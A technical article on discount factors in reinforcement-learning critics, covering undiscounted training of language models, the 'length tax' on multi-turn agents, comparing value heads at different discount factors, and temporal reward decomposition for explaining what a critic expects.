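The same survey finds that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1. This works because answers have a maximum length, which keeps the sum of rewards finite without discounting. The value of an unfinished answer is then the probability that the model will complete it correctly, however many tokens remain, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TPPO*.

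Length can still affect that probability through the token limit. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models whose reasoning grew past the limit, and the models' training accuracy fell. A low value late in an answer may therefore mean that the model is running out of tokens, even if its reasoning is sound.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes a model's three attempts to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The first gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. The second gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit. If cut-off answers earn 0, a critic with γ = 1 treats the wrong and unfinished attempts the same.

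In practice, critics estimate this probability poorly. Wang and colleagues measured the probability directly by having the model complete each answer 128 times from each of nine points. They checked whether the critic's value moved in the same direction as the measured success rate between neighbouring points. A standard critic got the direction right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last, which is no better than guessing. When the model wrongly claimed in one answer that x = 0 was the only solution, the measured success rate fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's value rose by 0.036.

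Wang and colleagues used a critic that adds up a small change for each token, which improved the direction score by 4 to 7 points at later checkpoints. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that making ordinary critics larger hardly helped. Its alternative is a critic that reasons about the partial solution before estimating the chance of success.

### Discounting mixes success with length

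At γ = 0.9999, a value of 0.37 could mean certain success after 10,000 tokens, a 61 per cent chance of success after 5,000 tokens, or a 37 per cent chance of immediate success.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, separate success from length with an approximation. Let p be the probability of success and L the average number of steps in a successful answer, including the one that ends it. The expected discounted reward J is then

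J ≈ p(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

The approximation replaces γ^n with 1 − n(1 − γ), which is accurate when n(1 − γ) is small. With p = 0.9, L = 1,001 and γ = 0.9999, it gives 0.810, while the exact figure is 0.814 if every success takes 1,001 steps. When success is certain but takes 10,000 tokens, the approximation gives 0 instead of 0.37. Ayoub and colleagues prove that the error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the maximum length. At γ = 0.9999, this bound is 0.084 for answers of up to 4,096 tokens, but it exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative for answers of up to 16,384.

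Their example shows how discounting can favour a worse policy. A risky policy finishes at step 2 and succeeds with probability p. A sure policy always succeeds, but finishes at step 4 with probability q and at step 3 otherwise. Their values are

risky: pγ, and sure: (1 − q)γ² + qγ³

The table uses p = 0.9 and two versions of the sure policy.

| Policy | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 1 |
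|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, 90% success | 0.810 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Sure, q = 0.5 | 0.770 | 0.975 | 1 |
| Sure, q = 0.8 | 0.745 | 0.972 | 1 |

The risky policy has the highest value at γ = 0.9 and the lowest at γ = 0.99. At γ ≈ 0.932, the risky policy and the sure policy with q = 0.5 are both worth 0.839, so an observer who saw only that value could not tell certain success from a 10 per cent chance of failure. The two sure policies are worth the same at γ = 1, and any discounting makes the faster one worth more.

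Ayoub and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever an agent chooses from finitely many policies. If γ is close enough to 1, the best discounted policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, its successful attempts are the shortest on average. Two policies with different expected rewards tie at only finitely many discount factors, so the ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the task. They recommend lowering γ until training accuracy begins to suffer.

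### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

They tested discounting with GRPO on four models. The smaller two gave these results on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade school) and MATH (competition level):

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
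| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

The two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, were each run on four harder tests. Their answers became 14 to 43 per cent shorter. Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons, by as much as 10 points, and fell by at most 1.2 points in the other two.

These results show that each model has a good discount factor, but not that any γ below 1 would work. Ayoub and colleagues kept only settings with training accuracy at least as high as the undiscounted model's, and reported the one with the shortest answers. When they tried a range of discount factors on another model, the lower ones shortened its answers further but could also reduce accuracy.

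They also discounted only for reasoning tokens. Discounting for the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 per cent, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. Since GRPO has no critic, the experiments show how discounting changes a model's behaviour but do not test how well a critic would learn the discounted values.

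### Reading success and length from two values

Two value heads could separate the probability of success from length. A head with γ = 1 outputs V₁, which equals the probability of success p because every reward is 0 or 1. If a second head with a lower γ outputs V_γ, the implied delay is ln(V_γ/V₁)/ln γ. This discounted mean length is the average number of tokens still to come in a successful answer, weighted towards shorter answers.

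Suppose a half-written answer has a 60 per cent chance of success, and a successful continuation is equally likely to take 1,000 or 10,000 more tokens, an average of 5,500. The table shows what an observer would infer for three values of the lower discount factor.

| Lower γ | Value at that γ | Discounted mean length | Effect of an error of 0.01 in that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.110 | 1,693 tokens | About 90 tokens |
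| 0.9999 | 0.382 | 4,520 tokens | About 260 tokens |
| 0.99999 | 0.568 | 5,399 tokens | About 1,760 tokens |

A discount factor closer to 1 brings the estimate closer to the true average but makes it more sensitive to errors in the values. That sensitivity could be a serious problem, because the critics in Wang and colleagues' tests tracked success so badly.

The two values also don't measure how long failures run, because failures add zero to both. A model that gives up as soon as it is stuck would have the same two values as one that writes another 30,000 tokens before failing, if their successes matched. To estimate the total text still to come, an engineer would need another head, such as one with a reward of 1 for finishing, whether the answer is right or wrong.

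A brief literature search found no language-model critic trained at both γ = 1 and a lower γ. Yeo and colleagues came close by giving each type of reward its own discount factor, but their method subtracts a single value from the combined total, which leaves no second value to compare. They found that a low γ worked well for a repetition penalty because it ties the penalty to the repeated tokens. A low γ on the correctness reward made the model abandon promising approaches too quickly, and its performance fell. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training a model with several discount factors, each tied to an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible". That would produce several behaviours, but the calculation above needs two values of the same behaviour.

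Jiang and colleagues estimate success and length together without a critic. From the question alone, their statistical model predicts the probability that an answer will be correct, wrong or still unfinished at any number of tokens up to the limit. The chance of finishing correctly at each token is the expected reward stream m_t, so these predictions are enough to calculate the value at any γ. Jiang and colleagues used them to choose a model and a token budget for each question. Under hypothetical prices, their method cost 53 per cent less on average than a strong alternative, but answered 96.4 per cent of questions correctly instead of 97.3. The predictions do not change as the answer develops, so they cannot replace a critic's value for a half-written text.

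Some evidence suggests that language models carry the necessary information internally. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) shows that a classifier can predict from a model's internal representations whether its reasoning will succeed, even before the first token. Piotrowski and others, cited by Jiang and colleagues, used such representations to predict the number of remaining tokens during writing. However, they predicted the length of all answers, while the pair of values would give the length of only the successful ones.

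### The length tax in agent training

A language model working as an agent takes many turns, each of which may include a call to an outside tool. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training discounts rewards by turn. The agents complete tasks across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. After every turn, the training program reruns the checks that define success and rewards any increase in the share passed. An agent that completes the task also earns a final reward of 1. The credit for a turn depends on all the rewards from that turn onward.

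Adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn. This reduces the credit that earlier turns get from those rewards by a fraction 1 − γ, or 5 per cent at γ = 0.95. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax. The tax is the same whether the extra turn is a pointless repetition or a necessary check of the list of alarms.

Removing the discount raised task completion at every model size. The figures are averages over three training runs.

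| Model size | Completion at γ = 0.95 | Completion at γ = 1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% | 3.1 |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% | 10.0 |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% | 13.5 |

The discounted agents learned to take fewer turns. When every attempt in a group succeeded, the shortest had the highest average credit 92 to 94 per cent of the time. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, that share fell to between 5 and 16 per cent.

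Most of the lost completions were on harder tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, discounting reduced the average number of turns on medium tasks from 21.5 to 18.0, and the success rate fell from 78.7 to 64.8 per cent. On hard tasks, the average fell from 31.2 to 24.1 turns, and the success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 per cent.

On the medium tasks, the agent trained without discounting succeeds 14 percentage points more often than the agent trained with it, but their discounted values can be almost equal. Suppose every success took the average number of turns and only the final reward counted. At γ = 0.95, the value at the start of a task would be 0.275 for the agent trained without discounting and 0.271 for the agent trained with it. At γ = 1, the values would be 0.787 and 0.648.

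When Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, completion fell by more than 4 points in the two larger models, with no clear difference in the smallest. This happened even though discounting within such groups only favours faster successes over slower ones. Their method was group-based and had no critic, so the discount acted directly on the credit for each turn.

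Preferring fewer turns is useful when the shortest method is also reliable. *GEM* (2025) describes an agent that had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the range with each guess. With smaller discount factors, the agent used fewer turns and approached the optimum, which *GEM* gives as 5.6 turns.

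## When do values at different discount factors describe the same future?

The implied delay makes sense only if both values come from the same expected reward stream. Many published agents have several value heads, but their designers mostly added them to improve performance, not to let an observer compare the values.

### A shared policy

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 at step 1 and a reward of 4 at step 10. At γ = 0.6, the early reward is worth 0.6 and the late one 0.024. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.99 and 3.618. The late reward is the better choice when γ is above about 0.857.

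Q-learning, a standard way to train action values, builds each training target from the highest-valued action in the next state. If a network applies this rule to each head separately, each head learns the value of the policy that is best for its own γ. The head at γ = 0.6 then outputs 0.6, the discounted value of the early reward, and the head at γ = 0.99 outputs 3.618, the discounted value of the late one. From these two values, the ratio formula gives a nonexistent reward of about 3.75 at step 3.6.

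| Policy behind the values | Value at γ = 0.6 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Implied delay in steps | Implied size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads: take the early reward | 0.6 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Both heads: take the late reward | 0.024 | 3.618 | 10 | 4 |
| Each head: take what is best for its own γ | 0.6 | 3.618 | 3.6 | 3.75 |

A third head may not expose the mistake. A head at γ = 0.9 would output 1.395, the value of the late reward. The three values almost exactly match those of a future with a reward of 0.60 now and another of 3.47 at step 14, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent expects both a small early reward and a large late one, when it can have only one.

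The mismatch can also produce a false warning of a penalty. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives a reward of 50 one step later and a penalty of 50 one step after that. The right branch is better only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. If heads at 0.5 and 0.9 each follow their own best policy, they output 12.5 and 10, which gives an implied delay of about −0.4 steps. Under a shared policy, a negative delay proves that the agent expects a penalty, but here an agent that acts on the 0.9 head goes left and never receives the penalty.

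Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, treats the different policies as an advantage. The agent learns one policy per discount factor, along with each policy's average undiscounted reward and average number of steps to the end of the episode. It can then pick a policy to suit a new deadline without retraining. If the only reward comes at the end, these two averages give that reward's expected size and delay without comparing values across discount factors.

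Heads trained on their own best actions are still comparable if the same policy is best for all of them. In finite problems, the best policy stops changing once γ is high enough, but *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) shows that this threshold can be very close to 1. In the paper's example, an agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward at every step, or walk to a distant place where the reward is 1 per step. If the small reward is 0.01, walking is better above γ = 0.955 when the distance is 100 steps, but only above 0.9954 when it is 1,000. Heads at 0.99 and 0.999 would share a policy in the first case but not in the second.

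A more dependable solution is to build every head's target from the same next action. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compares three choices of next action for agents that combine several learners: each learner's own best action, a random action, or the action the combined agent would take. With the first choice, the combined values can be impossible to achieve. Suppose two learners each assign a value of 1 to a different goal, reaching either goal ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Staying put for a step is worth 0.9 to each learner, or 1.8 in total, while going to either goal is worth only 1, so the agent never moves.

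If every head used random actions, their values would be comparable but would describe a random agent. The values describe what the combined agent will actually do only if every head uses the action that agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies this rule to heads that each value a different kind of reward, so that their values add up to the value of the total reward.

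### Which published agents have comparable heads?

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes an early model of this kind. Many small learners, each with its own γ, vote on an action, and all of them learn from the action the agent takes. They therefore share a policy, and the combined agent discounts roughly hyperbolically. However, each learner keeps its own estimate of the state of the world, so two learners with different estimates are valuing different futures, even under the same policy.

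Fedus and colleagues derive their hyperbolic values for a single policy, but they train one head per discount factor with standard Q-learning. They don't write out each head's target, but if each head uses its own best next action, as standard Q-learning implies, the heads can describe different policies. Their agent, which had ten heads, beat Rainbow, a strong improvement on DQN, in 14 of 19 Atari games. It did nearly as well when it acted only on the head with the largest γ, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning several values rather than from combining them.

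In Sun (2026), *Representation over Routing*, the heads do share a policy. A single PPO agent learns to land a simulated spacecraft, and its critic learns values at γ = 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 from the same flights. Sun tested whether the agent could learn which head to rely on, but a trainable selector soon put nearly all its weight on one head, and the agent failed to learn the task. A rule that favoured heads with small TD errors gave much of the weight to γ = 0.5, whose targets are the easiest to predict, and the landings were again poor. Sun then trained the policy on the 0.999 head alone and kept the other heads only as extra prediction tasks for the critic. Over five runs, this agent's worst result was better than that of a purely long-horizon agent, but the difference in average results was not statistically significant (p = 0.316).

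Samiei and colleagues also use a shared policy. Their agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted average value across ten heads, and sometimes a random one. Each head's target weights actions by their probability under this policy. The agent was designed to adapt its planning horizon when the task changes. Over a sequence of three tasks, it scored between 36 and 40 points per episode, comparable to the best single discount factor for each task. An observer would still have to allow for the random actions. The agent acts entirely at random at the start of each task and gradually reduces the share of random actions to 5 per cent, so the early values describe much more random behaviour than the final ones.

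The heads in Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), *Q(γ_H)*, are not generally comparable, because each head's target uses that head's own best next action. A mixture of the heads chooses what the agent does, so the agent may not follow any of the policies that its heads evaluate. The mixture gives more weight to long horizons when one action looks clearly better than the others. The agent learned well this way in a task where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, averaging 204 steps per episode over training, compared with 217 for the best method with a fixed γ.

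### Accuracy and spacing

Even heads with a shared policy can give a misleading delay if their values are slightly wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the fractional errors in V₁ and V₂, the implied delay shifts by

ln((1 + e₁)/(1 + e₂)) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

Equal fractional errors in the two values cancel, but opposite errors add up, and the formula magnifies them more when the discount factors are closer together. If one value is 5 per cent too high and the other 5 per cent too low, the estimated delay shifts by about 1 step for heads at 0.9 and 0.99, but by about 20 steps for heads at 0.99 and 0.995.

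Spacing the discount factors widely reduces this problem but suits only short delays, because a head at γ = 0.6 multiplies a reward 50 steps away by about 10⁻¹¹. The last column of the table shows the delays an observer might calculate for a reward of 1 at step 50 if each value could be wrong by up to 0.01.

| Discount factors | Shift from opposite 5% errors | Lower head's weight on step 50 | Implied delay with errors of up to 0.01 |
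|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.99 | 0.2 steps | 0.000000000008 | 8 steps or more, or no answer |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 1.1 steps | 0.005 | 39 steps or more, or no answer |
| 0.96 and 0.99 | 3.3 steps | 0.13 | 47 to 53 steps |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 9.9 steps | 0.36 | 46 to 54 steps |
| 0.99 and 0.995 | 19.9 steps | 0.61 | 44 to 56 steps |

"No answer" means the error can make the lower head's value zero or negative, so its logarithm is undefined. Among these pairs, 0.96 and 0.99 work best for a reward at step 50. A lower γ would be better for a reward at step 5.

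An observer who doesn't know the delay in advance needs value heads at several discount factors. *Separating value functions across time-scales* chooses discount factors so that each horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is twice the previous one. If one of two neighbouring values is 5 per cent too high and the other 5 per cent too low, the estimated delay shifts by about a fifth of the shorter horizon. The shift is 1.9 steps for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, and 20 steps for 0.99 and 0.995. The error thus stays roughly proportional to the delays that each pair is suited to measure.

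The heads' errors are unlikely to be equal. Sun points out that if rewards are at most R, values can be as large as R/(1 − γ), which is 2R at γ = 0.5 and 1,000R at γ = 0.999. Values with longer horizons also depend on more future events, so they are usually harder to learn.

An agent can perform well while its values are still far from correct. Albelaihi and Altahhan measured the gap between the highest and lowest heads in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and loses 1 point per step. Late in training, episodes lasted about 128 steps. If the values for such episodes were correct, the gap between the heads with discount factors 0.7 and 0.99 would average about 41 points, but the measured average was 8. Part of the shortfall could come from heads that value faster policies than the agent's own, but the long-horizon heads probably also had much left to learn.

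### A common reward scale

The heads must also estimate values for the same rewards in the same units. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the ratio of the heads' values, but other common adjustments do.

With the reward clipping common in Atari agents, a single reward of 4 at step 10 has an implied size of 1, but the implied delay is still correct. With several rewards, clipping can change the delay too. For a reward of 1 at step 1 and another of 100 at step 10, heads at 0.9 and 0.99 imply a delay of 9.8 steps. After clipping, both rewards count as 1 and the implied delay is 4.4 steps. Clipping can also change the policy. An agent choosing between 1 at step 1 and 4 at step 10 would receive 1 either way, so it would prefer the earlier reward at every γ below 1.

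Rainbow estimates probabilities for returns within a fixed range, which limits the values it can output. Fedus and colleagues set the top of this range at 10. A steady reward of 0.2 per step is worth 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99, but the second head can output at most 10, so the delay implied by the ratio of the two values falls from 24 steps to 17. The default range in RLHive's *hive.agents.rainbow* module is 0 to 200, so a head with that setting cannot output a negative value, however large the penalties ahead.

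Engineers often add small rewards for progress, called shaping bonuses, to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Suppose the goal pays 1 at step 10 and the agent also earns 0.05 at each of the ten steps before it. Value heads with discount factors 0.9 and 0.99 together imply a single reward of 1.49 after 7.5 steps. This is a fair summary of the rewards in training, but a poor guide to when the agent will reach the goal.

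One common kind of bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score for how promising a state is. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the bonuses lower the value of state s by exactly Φ(s), so an observer can add Φ(s) back to recover the original value. This works only for a head whose discount factor matches the γ in the bonus, because at any other discount factor the bonuses don't cancel in the same way.

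An engineer may rescale the heads to similar sizes because long-horizon values tend to be larger, for example by multiplying each value by 1 − γ. For heads at 0.9 and 0.99, this makes the ratio V₁/V₂ ten times too large and shortens every implied delay by 24 steps. A reward at step 10 then has an implied delay of −14 steps, which looks like evidence of a penalty. An observer who knows the scaling factors can undo the change. Differences in implied delay between states remain correct even if the observer doesn't know the factors. If the engineer also subtracts a different average from each head, the observer must add those averages back before using the ratio.

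The endless stream of reward at 0.081 per step has an implied delay of 24 steps for heads with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. If a time limit ends the episode after 100 steps, the value at 0.9 hardly changes, but the value at 0.99 falls from 8.1 to 5.1 and the implied delay drops to 19 steps. These time-limited values are correct during training but wrong for an agent that later runs without a limit.

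Time limits are especially confusing when the critic's input doesn't include the time. In a task that Samiei and colleagues used to compare single discount factors, a prize of 36 points disappears after 2,116 steps, but the state includes only the agent's position and direction. The critic must therefore give the same position and direction the same value before and after the prize disappears.

### Checks on a trained agent

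The training code is the best place to start, because it shows which next action each target uses, how the target handles time limits, and whether the code rescales rewards or values. If each head's target uses that head's own best action, an analyst can check whether the heads prefer the same actions. They need to agree at every state the agent may reach, because even a disagreement ten steps later means that their values describe different futures.

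Denis notes that, under a fixed policy with non-negative rewards, the value rises with γ. If a head with a larger γ gives a smaller value in such a task, something is wrong with the readout. Passing this test is only weak evidence that two values describe the same future, because the mismatched values of 0.6 and 3.618 pass it easily.

TD errors give a stronger test. The analyst lets the agent act and computes each head's TD errors using the value of the action the agent takes next. If a head's values are correct for the agent's policy, its errors average zero in every state. Suppose the agent in the first example acts on its 0.99 head and sets off for the late reward. After one step, the 0.6 head's value falls from 0.6 to 0.040, which gives a TD error of −0.58, while the 0.99 head's error is zero.

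The most direct check is to compare each head with sampled returns from the same policy:

1. Freeze the policy, including its rate of random actions.
2. Run many episodes from the same state and record the unclipped rewards, along with the rewards used in training.
3. Discount each record of training rewards at every head's γ, and average the totals.
4. Compare each average with the corresponding head's output, after undoing any normalisation.

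In the example, the sampled return at γ = 0.6 is 0.024, while the head outputs 0.6. At γ = 0.99, both are 3.618. The γ = 0.6 head is therefore the one that does not describe the agent's behaviour. Agreement with the sampled return would show that a head is accurate for the policy, but not that it reflects what the agent's original critic had learned.

Random rewards require more episodes. If a reward arrives half the time, always at the same step, about 400 episodes are enough to reduce the standard error to 5 per cent of the value. Using the same episodes for every γ helps because the sampling errors in the averages are then correlated. In this case, they change every average by the same proportion, so the implied delay is correct as soon as one episode contains the reward.

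An analyst who finds a mismatch can look for its source with the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, which estimates the expected reward at each future step. Weighting those estimates by powers of each γ and summing them should reproduce the heads' values. The method can also estimate different kinds of reward separately, which for a spacecraft would distinguish the landing reward from the shaping bonuses and fuel penalties along the way.

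## What does the extra readout add to the explanation of a critic?

Two value heads summarise the expected reward stream in two numbers. An engineer can add more outputs and train the network to predict the stream itself. Towers and colleagues do this with Temporal Reward Decomposition. Their network predicts each of the next N expected rewards, already discounted, and a final output covers all later rewards. These N + 1 outputs add up to the ordinary value.

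For the drone at γ = 0.95, the outputs are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for flying up. An observer can see from these lists that flying down brings a reward four times in a row, while flying up brings a single reward at the end.

### Learning a list of rewards

The first output is trained on the reward the agent receives. Each later output is trained on the output one place earlier at the next state, multiplied by γ, because a reward five steps away will be four steps away after one move. On the upper route, the first output becomes 4 at the state just before the chest, the second output becomes 3.80 at the state before that, and so on back to the start. All the outputs use the same next action, so they describe a single policy.

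Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum of the outputs, as with an ordinary critic. The outputs did not settle on the right list, which is unsurprising, since infinitely many lists add up to 3.26.

The experiments started with published DQN agents for three Atari games. A new network first learned from an old agent's recorded play and then played for itself, while an extra term in its training pushed it towards the old agent's actions. The new agents came close to the old ones' scores with every list length tested. Training was about 10 per cent slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, probably in part because of querying the old agent.

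With N = 40, the agent forecast rewards at fairly regular intervals. In one Space Invaders position, it expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps. It was confident about the first two, at steps 6 and 15, but its forecast for the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. In a Breakout position, it expected a reward about every 15 steps. Both patterns fit the games, in which a player can only shoot an alien or break a brick every so often.

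The lists can also show how two actions differ. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing brought an expected reward slightly sooner than waiting did, and after that the two forecasts were the same. The choice therefore affected only when the agent would collect the reward.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In one Breakout position, the next-step forecast depended mainly on the ball, while the forecast for step 40 depended more on the bricks. An analyst could draw similar maps for value heads at γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, but each map would combine effects on rewards at many delays.

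### Forecasts for a finished policy

Temporal Policy Decomposition, the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, leaves the agent unchanged and trains separate "explainers" to predict the outcomes of its policy. An explainer learns the expected discounted total over the next step, the next two steps, and so on. Subtracting each total from the next and undoing the discount gives the forecast for a single step.

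Their test case is a taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping the passenger off. It loses 1 point per move and 100 for running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish about five steps later. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. The state's value alone would not show that one unit of fuel changes the taxi's plan.

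The forecasts also show a possible penalty around step 10 when the taxi starts with 10 units. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that an engineer could use this to adjust the penalty and encourage refuelling. Because each event in this task has a fixed reward, forecasting each event's probability also separates the size of a reward from how likely it is.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones. Typical errors were between 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on the event. For actions that the policy chose, the largest error for each event averaged 12 to 28 points over ten training runs. For actions that it did not choose, this average reached 78 points for one event. Explanations of why an agent rejected an alternative rely on the forecasts for unchosen actions, so an analyst should check those forecasts individually.

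Other projects use variations of the same idea. *TalkToAgent* (2025) splits an action's value by both time and kind of reward, using a simulated future instead of a learned forecast. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise an earlier method of this type for following only the most likely future. Indiana University's *future reward timeline* replaces the value with forecasts that are more detailed for the near future than for the distant future. Forecasts of reward are still less common than forecasts of states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 10 methods that explain an action by its expected rewards and 16 that use expected states.

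### Two heads or forty outputs?

The table compares four readouts for the drone. The third uses an option in Temporal Reward Decomposition that adds the rewards of neighbouring steps together to reduce the number of outputs.

| Readout | Outputs per action | Flying down | Flying up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 0.95 | 1 | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Values at γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 | 2 | 3.52, 3.90 | 3.26, 3.84 |
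| Rewards in pairs of steps, then the rest | 3 | 0.95, 1.76, 0.81 | 0, 0, 3.26 |
| Rewards step by step, then the rest | 5 | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 |

The two values are enough to recover the chest's size and delay, but they summarise the four coins as a single reward. Two heads add little computation and therefore suit an agent that expects a single reward, but a list is much easier to interpret when the agent expects several.

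Unlike a value head, however, a list covers only a limited number of steps. The Atari agents use γ = 0.99, so if rewards come at a steady rate, 67 per cent of the value comes from step 40 onward and goes into the final output. Adding the rewards in groups of ten would extend a 40-entry list to 400 steps and leave only 2 per cent in the final output, but the observer would then know the timing only to within ten steps.

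An analyst can easily convert a list, except for the final output, into values at other discount factors. At γ = 0.5, for example, the coins are worth 0.94 and the chest 0.25. Converting noisy values into a list is much less reliable. Neither readout can show whether a payoff is certain, because both contain only expected rewards.

### Can a hidden difference explain a choice?

An agent that acts on one value treats futures with the same value alike. With a chest of 4.33 points, the drone's two routes tie, and a DQN agent would have no reason to prefer either. Replacing the coins with another future worth 3.52 would not change the agent's choice. A difference between futures that leaves the value unchanged therefore cannot explain the agent's choices.

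With PPO, the critic influences the choice even less directly, because it affects the policy only during training and only through its single value.

This objection is correct about ties, and it rules out some plausible explanations. The drone would choose a chest of 4.34 points over all four coins, so an observer who saw it fly down would be wrong to conclude that it prefers frequent small rewards.

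But an analyst may also want to know what produces the values. The drone acts on the difference between 3.52 and 3.26, and the list of expected rewards shows that this difference comes entirely from timing.

A list can also reveal a wrong forecast behind a correct value. Suppose the network predicts a chest of 4 points at step 4, but the real chest is at step 8 and holds 4.91 points. Both are worth 3.26 at γ = 0.95, so the value would match the average of sampled returns, but the list would not match the sampled rewards because none arrives at step 4. A head at γ = 0.99 based on the same forecast would give 3.84 instead of 4.53. The mistake would also matter if an engineer introduced a six-step limit, because the drone would then never reach the chest.

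The readout also lets us predict when a preference would reverse. If the chest held 4.5 points, flying up would be worth 3.67 at γ = 0.95, and the drone would choose it over the coins. Below γ ≈ 0.927, the coins would be worth more. Such a prediction holds only if the agent behaves the same way after its first move, and retraining the drone at a lower γ might change its later choices too.

### Can people use the forecasts?

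Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested four kinds of explanation on 100 people. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants saw a position and an explanation, then chose the goal they thought the agent was pursuing.

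Participants who saw a graph and description of the next 40 expected rewards were right 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 53.0 per cent for those who saw a video of the agent playing from a similar position. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The reward forecasts also received the lowest average ratings for confidence, ease and understanding.

Most of the improvement over guessing came from the agent trying to lose a life. It received a penalty of 0.5 for every step it survived, so its forecasts were negative. Participants identified its goal 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 30 per cent for the other three goals.

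An ordinary critic would have been enough to identify that agent, because a future with only penalties has a negative value at any discount factor. The study therefore gives little evidence that people benefited from the timing information. Participants also were not asked when a reward would come or whether a forecast was wrong, and a list of expected rewards is better suited to those questions.

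### Whose expectation is it?

What a forecast reveals about a critic depends on how the engineer trained it. There are three main options.

Heads trained with the critic help shape the hidden layers they share with it, so their outputs reflect a critic that their training has also changed. The retrained Atari agents, for instance, are new networks. Their forecasts cannot prove that the old agents expected the same rewards, even though the old and new agents play similarly.

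Temporal Reward Decomposition has an advantage here because the agent acts on the sum of the rewards it forecasts, so the forecasts are part of the decision. If an agent acts on its γ = 0.99 head, an extra head at γ = 0.9 plays no part in its choices and could be accurate even if the value behind those choices were wrong.

**Heads fitted to frozen features.** An engineer can leave a trained critic unchanged and fit new heads to its features, which are the numbers in one of its hidden layers. A successful fit shows that the features can be used to predict the new head's target, but not that the critic uses them that way. Suppose a game displays a countdown to the next reward, and one hidden unit tracks it, but the original value head gives that unit a weight of zero. A new head could predict the delay perfectly from that unit, even though changing the unit would not affect the original head's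 output.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap in language models acting as agents in a small grid world. They trained a probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity from a network's hidden activity. In 34 to 58 per cent of all states, the probe identified the best move but the language model chose a worse one. Pushing the hidden activity in the probe's direction had only limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Probe results also call for caution because probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to favour directions that don't reliably predict what an intervention will do (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026).

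A poor fit can be misleading too, because the features depend on the training method. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO on the same maze with nearly identical networks. DQN learned similar features for positions with equivalent roles in the maze, while PPO, whose policy and critic shared their hidden layers, learned similar features for positions with the same best action. Only 5 per cent of pairs with the same best action were equivalent in the maze, so a head fitted to PPO's features might be poor at distinguishing positions with very different delays.

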